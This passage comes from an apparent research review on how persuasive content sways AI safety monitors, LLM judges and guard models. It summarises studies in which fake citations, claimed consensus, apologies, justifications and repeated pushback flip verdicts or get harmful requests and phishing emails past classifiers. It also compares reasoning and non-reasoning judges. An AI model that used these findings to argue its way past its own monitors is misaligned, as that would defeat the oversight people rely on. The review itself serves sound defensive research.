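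The earlier experiments conflict with the general claim that reasoning has no effect on persuadability. Thinking made models more vulnerable to misleading background statements but more resistant to another model's arguments. Both experiments used exam questions, where working through the problem obviously helps. The claim is more plausible for short safety texts, where reasoning often adds little accuracy.

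Researchers could test this with the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B that Na trained. They could add the same justifications to harmful and harmless prompts and calculate *D* for each kind of prompt. The two versions are well suited to this test because they had almost the same F1 without arguments, so a large *D* would be hard to attribute to a difference in initial accuracy.

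## Whether models that write no reasoning can be argued with

If monitors are persuadable because they write reasoning traces, a model that cannot write one should be hard to persuade. Typed decision models are a good test of this because they return only a probability for each allowed answer.

### Turning a language model into a typed decision model

A language model converts the text it has read into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses them to score every token the model could write next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A typed decision model does the reading in the same way but needs a score only for each allowed answer. If the scores for *K* answers are *s₁* to *s_K*, a standard way to turn them into probabilities is

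*P(k | x)* = exp(*s_k*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

The software reads off these probabilities and stops, so the model never gets to write anything.

Developers obtain the scores in different ways. Perplexity added a new component to produce them, while Together AI's Tev1 keeps the original last layer and answers with a single letter. Five of the eight typed models that Lukassen and colleagues tested are versions of Qwen that their developers trained further to score options. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed what Jev is built on, but it trains Jev to give probabilities that match how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts Jev gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

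The model still receives the same input. A typed expense checker would process the employee's note about full restaurants along with the price and the meal policy, so the note could still affect its verdict directly.

### Twelve tests on fifteen judges

Lukassen and colleagues gave the same prompts to eight typed models and seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Each prompt contained a question and two answers, one of them better. Nine of the twelve tests came from CALM, a collection of tests for biases in LLM judges, and the researchers added the other three. The LLM judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, typically 90 to 540 tokens, and the typed models wrote nothing.

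In the table, a judge counts as biased if the cue clearly changed more than five verdicts in 100 beyond those that change by chance. The verdict should change in the row for broken reasoning, so the figures there are for flaws the judge missed.

| Cue | Typed models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges with a bias (of 5) | Errors per 100 beyond chance, typed models | Errors per 100 beyond chance, 2026 LLM judges |
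|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 8 | 5 | 24 to 39 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 | 8 to 38 | 26 to 35 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 | 8 to 18 | 9 to 32 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 | 3 to 27 | 1 to 6 |
| Answers in reverse order | 8 | 0 | 8 to 24 | 1 to 6 |
| Worse answer attributed to a strong model | 3 | 0 | 2 to 21 | 1 to 6 |
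| Padding in the better answer | 3 | 5 | 2 to 14 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 to 12 | 2 to 10 |
| Note naming a minority group | 1 | 0 | 2 to 9 | 0 to 2 |
| Note naming a neutral group | 0 | 0 | 2 to 5 | −1 to 2 |
| Irrelevant remark | 0 | 1 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 7 |

Every typed model is biased in at least three tests, and Kev is biased in eight. The typed models are biased in 5.5 tests on average, and the 2026 LLM judges in 4. Much of that gap comes from the test of answer order, which has little to do with persuasion. Answer order biases all eight typed models and none of the 2026 judges. Without that test, the averages are 4.5 and 4.

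Emotional tone lowered accuracy the most. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the median typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The same tones on the worse answer hardly affected accuracy, so the models were mostly penalising emotional writing. The 2026 LLM judges did no better, with median accuracy falling from 97% to 30%. Two of those judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also have hidden reasoning that users cannot turn off, which the researchers set to low effort. Beyond what chance would explain, tone changed 38 of every 100 verdicts for GPT-6.1 Sol and 31 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 29 to 35 for the other three judges.

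Some of these changed verdicts may not be errors. Both answers in each pair reach the correct result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. Rewriting it in an angry tone could make it less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues say their data can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of lost clarity. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports similar tests and repeats the analysis on audited rewrites. The results changed by a few points at most, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the judges are biased by tone.

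The typed models seem to compare worst with the LLM judges when the prompt claims that a majority prefers one answer. This claim biased five typed models, changing 12 to 27 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, but none of the 2026 LLM judges. Larger claimed majorities had more effect, with the median typed model keeping 87% of its verdicts when the prompt claimed that 60% of people preferred the worse answer, and 80% when it claimed 90%. In one printed reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim and sets it aside because popularity doesn't measure accuracy. Writing an explanation might encourage this kind of check. Jev also got the item right, giving the better answer a probability of 93%.

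Typed models also have some ability to tell good reasoning from bad in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. When the researchers broke the reasoning in the better answer, the median typed model switched to the other answer in 96% of cases, and the median 2026 LLM judge did so in 93%.

### Typed models and the model they came from

Perplexity Decider and Clef, a typed model from Cloudflare, are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the LLM judges. The claimed majority changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance in Qwen, 26 in Perplexity Decider and 27 in Clef. Qwen's figure is slightly too low because it is a noisier judge, but the earlier formula corrects it only to about 7.

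Other cues give a different picture:

| Verdicts changed per 100 beyond chance | Qwen3.8-27B | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Emotional tone | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The typed versions respond far more than Qwen does to what other people supposedly think, but somewhat less to tone and padding. If the missing explanation accounts for the difference in the first row, explanations would seem to protect against some cues and not others. But the typed versions also differ from Qwen in training and request format, so the missing explanation may not be responsible at all.

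The two kinds of judge also tend to fail on the same prompts. When a cue changed one judge's verdict, it changed the verdict of a judge of the other kind 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict held. Lukassen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the prompt's effect on how easily verdicts flip from the effects of the judge and the test. The prompt effects for typed models and 2026 LLM judges had a correlation of 0.95. So a written explanation may change how many verdicts flip, but it has little influence on which prompts are vulnerable.

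One reason for the overlap is that cues mostly change close verdicts. In nine of the eleven tests where the verdict should have stayed the same, the typed models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. In the other two tests, tone and the citation on the better answer also changed confident verdicts.

### Instructions and arguments

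Wu and Lim (2026) found in *Decision Hijacking* that injected instructions steered Jev to the attacker's chosen action in 9 of 510 cases (1.8%). But Wang, Chi and Jiang found that outside comments that added no facts overturned 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions, and 47 to 67% of correct decisions by five other typed models.

The gap suggests that a model can be poor at following planted instructions and still be easy to argue into a wrong decision, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Wu and Lim counted only cases where the model chose one particular action, while Wang and colleagues counted any wrong decision and allowed up to 100 queries per item. When Wu and Lim let the attacker use Jev's probabilities as feedback, the rate for instructions rose only to 3.5%. The task matters more than this feedback. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried four instructions on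 a wider range of tasks, and on 41.9% of items at least one of the four led Jev to the attacker's answer.

The result for comments is fairly reliable. A separate model checked the 75 successful attacks on Jev and found no added facts or other violations in 65 of them. Counting only those 65 lowers the success rate to 30.1%. When the researchers repeated each of the 75 attacks five more times, 72 produced a wrong decision every time. Repeating an item without any comment changed 1.4% of decisions.

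Jev was most vulnerable when it had to make an overall judgment. The comments overturned 59.7% of its correct answers about long stories, compared with 17.6% on yes-or-no reading questions and 15.5% on ratings of film reviews, counting only attacks that passed the check. A fixed opinion taken from *JevAdvBench* (2026) and attributed to an observer overturned half of Jev's correct answers about the stories and none on the yes-or-no questions. Many safety policies also ask for overall judgments, such as whether a story glorifies violence.

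A model therefore doesn't need to write reasoning to be persuaded, so deliberation can't be the only source of the weakness. It may still make a persuadable model easier or harder to persuade. Wang and colleagues didn't run their search against a reasoning model, and the LLM judges in the bias study wrote only short explanations.

### One base model with and without reasoning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a like-for-like test in *Too Fast to Doubt?*. They built 1,440 simulated web pages, each with some numbers and a question about them, such as which of two numbers is larger. An outside comment on the page gave either a false answer or a false interpretation of the numbers. Four typed models averaged 91.0% accuracy without misleading comments. On 81.2% of the pages, at least one of the two comments led the model to give the attacker's answer.

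False answers worked better on hard problems, while false interpretations worked better on easy ones. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the models guessed from the comment when they couldn't do the calculation, and calculated correctly from the false numbers when they could. If so, a model can accept a false premise and work out what follows from it without writing out any reasoning, much as a reasoning monitor can in its trace.

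The researchers then used 48 of the problems to compare Luna Decisions, OpenAI's typed model, with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model that shares its base. The table shows how often the 96 misleading comments led each model to give the attacker's answer.

| Misled by the comment | Original instructions | Told to weigh outside claims cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 35.4% | 19.8% |
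| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 16.7% | 4.2% |

Li, Wu and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the typed model, Luna Decisions, and the reasoning model, GPT-6 Luna. With the cautious instruction, accuracy on pages with misleading comments was 38.5% for Luna Decisions and 95.8% for GPT-6 Luna at low effort. GPT-6 Luna used fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average, and its average delay was 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for Luna Decisions. They attribute the typed model's weakness to skipping reasoning.

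By the paper's own figures, reasoning accounts for less than half of the improvement. With the original instructions, the comments misled Luna Decisions 59 times, the chat model without reasoning 34 times and the chat model with reasoning 16 times. Switching to the chat model without reasoning therefore prevented 25 of the 43 errors avoided. With the cautious instruction, the same switch prevented 30 of 45. Something else about the chat version, perhaps its training or the form of the request, made the larger difference.

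Reasoning still helped the chat model considerably, cutting the number of successful comments from 34 to 16 and from 19 to 4. This is good evidence that reasoning can protect a model, and it fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer. But all 48 problems were arithmetic with the correct numbers on the page, and a monitor judging whether a request is harmful seldom has such a firm basis for rejecting a false claim.

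Two other results show that the benefit isn't general. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts in every judge that writes text, including Claude Opus with thinking on, and 17 to 28% in several typed models. *JevBreak* (2026) found that reasoning made injected commands less effective but raised the success rate of a plainly stated false result from 36.1% to 44.8%.

Typed models' confidence also doesn't reliably drop when they are misled. When comments contained false answers, the accuracy of one version of Jev fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%. An operator who sent only uncertain verdicts for human review would miss many of these errors. The same problem occurs with the reasoning monitors whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

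### Guard models and encoders

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested Jev on safety decisions alongside five LLM judges and two kinds of purpose-built classifier. They measured how often a system that had flagged a harmful item let the item through after something was added to it.

Jev was the hardest to argue into letting harmful requests through. Plain self-justifications succeeded at most 1% of the time against Jev and 6% against the LLM judges. The most effective framing got 9% of flagged requests past Jev, 15 to 28% past three GLM models and 56% past GPT-6 Astra. However, that framing also changed what the message asked for, so letting the message through wasn't necessarily wrong. Jev also raised more false alarms, flagging 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17% for the LLM judges.

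Jev lost this advantage on phishing emails, where a judge has to weigh several clues together. Forged claims that an earlier check had cleared the email got up to 29% of flagged emails past Jev and 33% past GPT-6 Astra, but only 8 to 11% past the GLM models. The ranking of typed models and LLM judges can therefore reverse from one safety task to another. The systems ran in their default configurations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

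Llama Guard 3, which returns a label without reasoning, did worst. A single justification made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged. It gave the same verdict whenever the researchers repeated an email, so the justification caused all of these misses. The same justification had no effect on Jev and made the LLM judges miss between 0 and 28%.

Encoder classifiers might behave differently, because they are usually smaller and many learn one narrow task. Li, Huang and colleagues added the justification to texts containing injected instructions, and found that Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier that looks for such instructions, flagged more of the texts. An encoder that has learned to associate excuses with attacks could resist persuasion, although it might also block people who give honest explanations.

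Laya, an encoder among the typed models that Wang and colleagues attacked, was much easier to sway. Comments without new facts overturned 54% of its correct decisions, compared with 15% of Jev's on the same items. But laya was weak to begin with. It answered only 72 of 100 yes-or-no questions and 33 of 100 ratings correctly, so some of the overturned decisions may have been little better than guesses. Neither laya nor Prompt Guard 2 closely resembles LeanGuard, which was trained to recognise harmful requests and replies in general.

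## Whether reasons or social pressure move the verdict

An employee who wants the dinner claim approved can give a reason, such as the note about full restaurants. They can also write that a tax expert considers the claim reasonable or that most colleagues would approve it, or express remorse about the cost. These appeals to authority, consensus and contrition don't affect whether the dinner fits the meal policy.

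One view holds that deliberation makes a monitor easier to persuade because the monitor may adopt an argument's steps as its own. A social appeal has no steps to adopt, and a single-pass classifier can respond to it as easily as a reasoning monitor can. If social appeals change verdicts as often as arguments do, weighing arguments can't be the main weakness.

An expert's opinion can be good evidence, so a judge that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. In most of the experiments below, though, researchers invented the experts and majorities and left the facts of the case unchanged.

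### Appeals inside the judged text

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested rhetorical appeals on 14 LLM judges. The judges graded solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, and every solution contained an error that the researchers had deliberately inserted using GPT-4o. The researchers added one of seven appeals to each solution without changing the mathematics. For example, a consistency appeal refers to similar reasoning that the judge supposedly approved earlier, and a reciprocity appeal is a request for a fair return on the writer's effort. The table gives the change in score for four of the judges, averaged over six sets of problems.

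| Appeal | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +2.4% | +4.0% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | +2.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Shared identity or values | +1.5% | +1.1% | +4.6% | 0.0% |
| Expert authority | +1.4% | +0.9% | +4.6% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Claimed majority | +1.4% | −0.4% | +0.6% | −4.5% |
| Pity | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

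The largest rise on any one problem set was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for 40 competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19 after a consistency appeal. GPT-4o gave lower scores to solutions that included a claim that most people agreed with them. Hwang and colleagues count an appeal as successful if it raises the average score at all. By that standard, claims of majority agreement succeeded in 11 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, about what chance would produce. Most of the changes are small, and the experiment included no neutral sentence of similar length for comparison.

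Combining a consistency appeal with an appeal to identity raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 7.8% on average, twice the sum of the two appeals' separate effects.

The most direct evidence on deliberation comes from a small follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-14B on one set of problems. When they asked this judge to reason step by step, the appeals tended to raise its scores further, and its justifications often included the persuasive language. Wang, Tang and colleagues saw the same process in DeepSeek-R1's traces, but here the appeals contained no argument. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore also amplify social pressure, at least in one fairly weak judge. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the appeals to consistency and pity but not those to identity and reciprocity.

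Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found a far larger effect from apologies, although the largest figure comes from an artificial test. They asked 11 LLM judges which of two chatbot replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In the artificial test, the second reply was a copy of the first with an apology in front, so the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, a net preference of up to 98%. Eight other judges preferred it by 39 to 83 points. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus called nearly every pair a tie.

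When two replies are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide every comparison. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also compared replies from different chatbots, adding the apology to all of one chatbot's replies. This raised that chatbot's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by about 6 points on average, even though the apology doesn't make a reply any safer.

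The apology may have swayed these judges through a false claim or a learned association, rather than through contrition or argument. It included a statement that the chatbot could not respond to the request, and then the response followed. A judge might have believed this false claim of refusal. GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 were similarly more vulnerable to added claims than to tone-only additions in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Apologies also accompany real refusals, so a judge could have learned in training to associate them with safety.

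None of the same 11 judges clearly preferred a reply that cited a fake authority, and several marked it down. Command R chose the version without the citation by a margin of 48 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant leave the reason open.

### What has changed in newer judges

Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, LLM judges from 2026 resisted claims of majority support, but they reacted to emotional tone and invented citations at least as much as the two judges from 2024 did. Developers seem to have made judges largely resistant to one social cue, perhaps the best-known one, but not to such cues in general.

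Apologies may also sway judges less than they once did. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared refusals from successive models and found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models apologise less than their earlier ones. A judge trained on recent refusals would have less basis for treating an apology as a sign of safety. Repeating the test with identical replies on current judges would show whether the bias has faded.

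Models' deference to sources appears to be separate from their tendency to agree with users. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models wrong answers with endorsements ranging from a hedged suggestion to a verified source. Models generally complied more often as the endorsement got stronger, and in most of them a source had more influence than a user who endorsed the same answer. In three open models, removing the internal signal that represents a source reduced agreement with the wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, far more than removing the signal for a user did. Training a monitor not to defer to users may therefore leave its deference to supposed experts intact.

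However, authority doesn't always make a source more persuasive. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied the source of a claim and the quality of its evidence independently. On a claim about the keto diet, a Qwen model changed its position a lot when an anonymous Reddit user cited a pilot study. When the World Health Organization cited a randomised trial, the model hardly changed its position or moved in the opposite direction. With absolutist claims, more authoritative sources tended to push models further from the claim.

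### Nine judges under pushback

Appeals may work differently after a verdict, when someone is openly disagreeing with the judge. The largest test of this is *Jagged Judges*, which covered safety, toxicity, the detection of AI-written text, and the evaluation of political answers. The researchers gave nine judges 14 tasks drawn from six datasets, with answers either chosen from two options or given on a five-point scale. After each verdict, they challenged the judge for up to ten turns.

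Four scripted challenges repeated the same message every turn. The mildest only expressed doubt. The others gave an argument for the opposite verdict, attributed such an argument to an expert, or claimed that three reviewers disagreed and gave an argument from each. In the adaptive version, another language model read the whole conversation and wrote a new challenge each turn. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped, averaged over the judges. On the five-point scale, a flip generally means a move of at least two points.

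| Verdicts flipped | Two options, first turn | Two options, tenth turn | Five points, first turn | Five points, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Argument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Argument from an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus, three arguments | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

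The paper's headline flip rates are higher, ranging across tasks from 25 to 71% for scripted challenges and from 62 to 91% for the adaptive persuader. The scripted range matches the results for claimed consensus on the two-option tasks. Milder challenges flipped as few as 2% of verdicts on some five-point tasks. In the adaptive range, a verdict counts as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded, while a single persuader succeeded about half the time.

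Naming an expert barely increased first-turn flips, adding 2.1 points on two-option tasks and 0.4 points on five-point tasks. The arguments with and without an expert came from the same prepared set. The argument itself also made little difference by the tenth turn, when a judge that had read the same doubt ten times was slightly more likely to have changed its verdict than one that had read the same argument ten times.

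Claimed consensus was the strongest opening on both scales. In one safety dataset, WildGuard, a repeated argument flipped 3.4% of five-point verdicts and a claimed consensus flipped 39.5%. Social pressure may not explain this difference, because the consensus message also contained three arguments instead of one, and one of the three may have been especially convincing. A message that claimed a consensus but gave only one argument would separate the two explanations. In 13 of the 14 tasks, cycling through all four scripted challenges flipped fewer verdicts than repeating the consensus claim.

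Scripted challenges had most of their effect within a few turns, whereas the adaptive persuader kept gaining until the end. It could respond to each reason the judge gave, which suggests that an argument's content matters more when the argument addresses the judge's own rationale. The persuader could also use emotional appeals and reframing, so good arguments may not have been solely responsible for its success. Still, the result suggests a specific disadvantage of explaining a verdict, since a persistent opponent can use the explanation to decide what to attack.

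The researchers chose borderline items, which raises the flip rates for scripted challenges, but those challenges still flipped 12 to 20% of verdicts on an unselected sample from WildGuard. The adaptive rate was nearly the same on both sets, at 70.3% for the unselected sample and 69.7% for the selected items. Some of the remaining instability also reflects ambiguity in the items. Claimed consensus flipped 37.0% of two-option verdicts on items where WildGuard's human annotators had disagreed, and 26.6% where they had all agreed.

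Most flips were corrupting, and *Jagged Judges* concludes that pressure degrades accuracy in nearly all conditions. The answer format strongly affected which errors resulted. Flips leaned towards the restrictive verdict only when there were two options, and leaned towards the permissive verdict on the five-point scale. When the researchers challenged five-point verdicts on WildGuard with a plain argument, 97% of the few flips moved towards "safe". An operator who asks a monitor for a score might therefore see more missed harms and fewer false alarms under pushback than one who asks for a yes or no.

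### Authority against argument

*Jagged Judges* always paired the expert with an argument. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested the two separately. It had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in 100 pairs, then challenged each choice with simple doubt, disagreeing experts, or reasoning for the other answer. The challenges reversed 49% of verdicts overall and 74% when they cited experts. If all three kinds were equally common, doubt and reasoning must have reversed about 37% on average. Without a challenge, the judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and none when a neutral message asked them to reconsider.

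A second test by the same researchers complicates the impression from these figures that authority is far more persuasive than argument. In the first test, the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected. In the second, it favoured one of the two answers regardless of which the judge had chosen, so it supported the verdict in about half the cases. The flip rate fell to 19.4% overall and 31.7% with experts.

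The challenges did not move the judges towards the answer they favoured. The judges chose that answer 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after the neutral message, whereas judges that followed experts or arguments should have chosen it more often after a challenge. Together with the flip rate, these figures imply that the judges gave up about 18% of their verdicts when the challenge disagreed with the verdict and about 21% when it agreed. In this test, at least, the challenges seem to have made the judges change their verdicts without persuading them of a particular answer. The 18% for opposing challenges is also far below the 49% in the first test, so the two tests probably differed in some other way as well.

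Dutta and Moharir also compared the judges' explanations before and after a reversal. On average the two explanations overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers take this as a sign of rationalisation after the fact, in which a model writes its reasoning to match a verdict it has already reached. The evidence is weak, because a judge correcting a real mistake would also need new reasons. Measuring the overlap between two explanations of the same unchanged verdict would make the figure easier to interpret.

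The experiment also shows why the share of corrupting flips can mislead. In the first test, 64% of the flips that the researchers could check against human preferences were corrupting. Yet the judges flipped 54% of their wrong verdicts and only 45% of their right ones. Most flips were corrupting because 68% of the verdicts were initially right.

### Arguments without a person behind them

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of arguments alone, without a person disagreeing with the model. Seven models, all with reasoning turned off, answered exam questions in 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, with a mean of 48.7%.

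Arguments can therefore sway models without explicit social pressure, but their length made little difference overall. One-sentence arguments succeeded 48.4% of the time on average, and ten-sentence ones 50.2%. The longer arguments did about ten points better against two smaller Qwen models, but slightly worse against the three most resistant models. If models reached wrong verdicts mainly by copying an argument's steps, the longer arguments should have had a clear advantage. But none of these models wrote a reasoning trace before answering, so the experiment can't rule this out for reasoning monitors.

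Part of the effect may be social, because a model that sees reasoning for another option right after its own answer could take this as a sign that it was wrong. Comparing each argument with a message that named the other option but gave no reason would show how much the reasoning contributed. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* suggests that it could be very little, since a wrong answer with no source or argument was enough to move the tested model in most cases.

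Attribution did have a consistent effect. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told models that they had written the argument in an earlier session, the flip rate rose in all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B. This resembles the consistency appeal, the most effective of the seven appeals in the maths grading experiment. Both refer to the judge's own past judgment, which a monitor with no memory of earlier sessions cannot check.

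The choice of argument mattered more than its length. When the researchers used the ten-sentence argument that had flipped the most models on each question, the mean flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. This supports the suspicion that the three arguments in the *Jagged Judges* consensus message account for some of its success. Subject mattered even more, as models gave up 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in questions about moral disputes, where it is harder to prove an argument wrong.

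### What a single flip rate hides

Huang and Zhang tested pressure without any argument. Eleven models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, and a user then replied with one sentence. Depending on the condition, the user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without offering another. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed than in the same conversation without that sentence.

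| Increase in changed verdicts, in points | Opposite opinion, fairly confident | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5-mini looks highly persuadable in the first column and fairly robust in the second, while Sonnet 4.6 shows the reverse. Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01, so a model's rank under one did not predict its rank under the other. The correlations within each kind were above 0.8. Insults moved models less than polite disputes did. If a study uses only one kind of pressure, its ranking of monitors can therefore depend heavily on which kind it chose, and so can the result of comparing one reasoning monitor with one single-pass classifier.

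Pressure also made many of the models more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whether the question asked if the action was wrong or if it was acceptable. The largest shift, in Sonnet 4.6, was 26.4 points. Under pressure, a monitor with the same tendency would miss more harms if asked whether a text is harmful, and raise more false alarms if asked whether it is safe.

In the arithmetic test described earlier, pressure without reasons tended to make Sonnet 4.6 recalculate and Haiku 4.5 give in. Both models ran without a thinking mode, so any recalculation took place in the reply itself. Sonnet 4.6 recalculated in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70 to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85 and 94% of the replies with recalculation ended on the correct side. When a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, Haiku 4.5 abandoned its earlier answer in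 98% of the replies that showed no work.

On the moral questions, models that had already written out their reasons were only slightly harder to sway. Huang and Zhang compared an earlier answer that contained only the verdict with one that also contained the model's own rationale. The rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by 3.1 points on average. Filler text of the same length, which claimed that the model had deliberated but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction.

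In arithmetic, pressure raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 abandoned a correct answer by only 4 to 6 points when the earlier reply included a full correct derivation, compared with 17 to 32 points when it gave just the number and the verdict. But a derivation with one corrupted step also made the model more likely to keep a wrong answer when it was disputed. The effect was less clear on new problems, and Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite under an opposing opinion. Written reasoning can therefore make a verdict harder to change, even when it is wrong.

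### The same pushback with reasoning on and off

*Jagged Judges* challenged all nine judges in the same way, so its results allow a rough comparison between models that reason and models that don't. The three judges with reasoning turned on were the most stable. In the most closely matched pair, Grok-4.1 kept 81.2% of its verdicts with reasoning and 64.6% without it, though the gap varied by type of task.

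| Verdicts kept under pushback | Grok-4.1, reasoning off | Grok-4.1, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (six tasks) | 62% | 85% |
| Toxicity (two tasks) | 69% | 91% |
| Political answers (four tasks) | 66% | 83% |
| Detecting AI-written text (two tasks) | 63% | 57% |

Verdicts were more stable with reasoning in 12 of the 14 tasks. In the other two, the judge had to infer from style alone whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when the judge has something to check, such as a safety policy. The difference also appeared under adaptive pressure, when Grok-4.1 Reasoning acted as the persuader and flipped 55% of the verdicts of the version without reasoning but only 19% of its own. Models don't generally resist their own arguments this well, since Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded itself more often than it persuaded any other group of judges. Chance doesn't explain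 the gap either, because the reasoning version of Grok was less consistent than the other version when it was given the same input again.

These results count only weakly against the view that reasoning makes a judge easier to persuade. The two versions of Grok may differ in training as well as in reasoning, and the 17-point gap between them is smaller than the 28-point gap between two OpenAI models that both ran with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 kept 70% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%.

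A higher retention rate doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge, because the rates also count wrong verdicts that a better judge would have corrected. *Jagged Judges* doesn't separate, for each model, the flips that corrected a verdict from those that made it wrong. The judges without a reasoning mode could also write freely when they answered a challenge, so they weren't acting as single-pass classifiers. Finally, the challenges came after the verdict, whereas a monitor reads an embedded justification before it gives one.

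Few safety monitors face ten rounds of pushback, and Codex and Claude Code both limit an agent's retries. The first turn is therefore closer to practice, and the case for reasoning is weaker there. Averaged over the four scripted challenges, Grok-4.1 without reasoning gave up only 9% of its verdicts on the first turn.

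## How effort and expertise change what persuades human adjudicators

People also judge cases after hearing from interested parties, and psychologists have studied for decades how the effort people put into a judgment changes what persuades them. If the expense claim went to a human manager, one with time to spare might compare the note about full restaurants with the meal policy, while a busy one might approve the claim because the employee mentions that a tax expert thought it reasonable.

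### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people evaluate the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or likability, and may not evaluate the arguments at all. Shelly Chaiken drew a similar distinction between systematic and heuristic processing. People are more likely to take the central route when the outcome matters to them and they can follow the argument.

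The theory predicts that careful thinkers respond more to the quality of an argument and less to cues, not that they are harder to persuade. If the same were true of monitors, writing out reasoning would protect a monitor from a fake expert or a weak excuse, but make it more vulnerable to a well-made argument for the wrong verdict.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the theory on 145 University of Missouri students. Each student heard a recording arguing for a compulsory exam before graduation. The researchers told half of them that the change might come the following year, and the other half that it would come in ten years, too late to affect them. They attributed the recording either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Its eight arguments were either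 strong, with statistics and other data, or weak, with quotations and personal opinions. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The table gives average agreement with the proposal in standard deviations, where 0 is the average of everyone tested. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Agreement with the exam | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, high-school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, high-school class |
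|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam could affect, strong arguments produced about 1.1 units more agreement than weak ones, while attributing the arguments to the commission rather than the high-school class added only 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments added about 0.3 units and the commission about 0.7. Averaged over the four kinds of recording, agreement was almost the same in both groups (0.07 and −0.03), so a personal stake changed what persuaded the students but hardly changed how much the recordings persuaded them overall.

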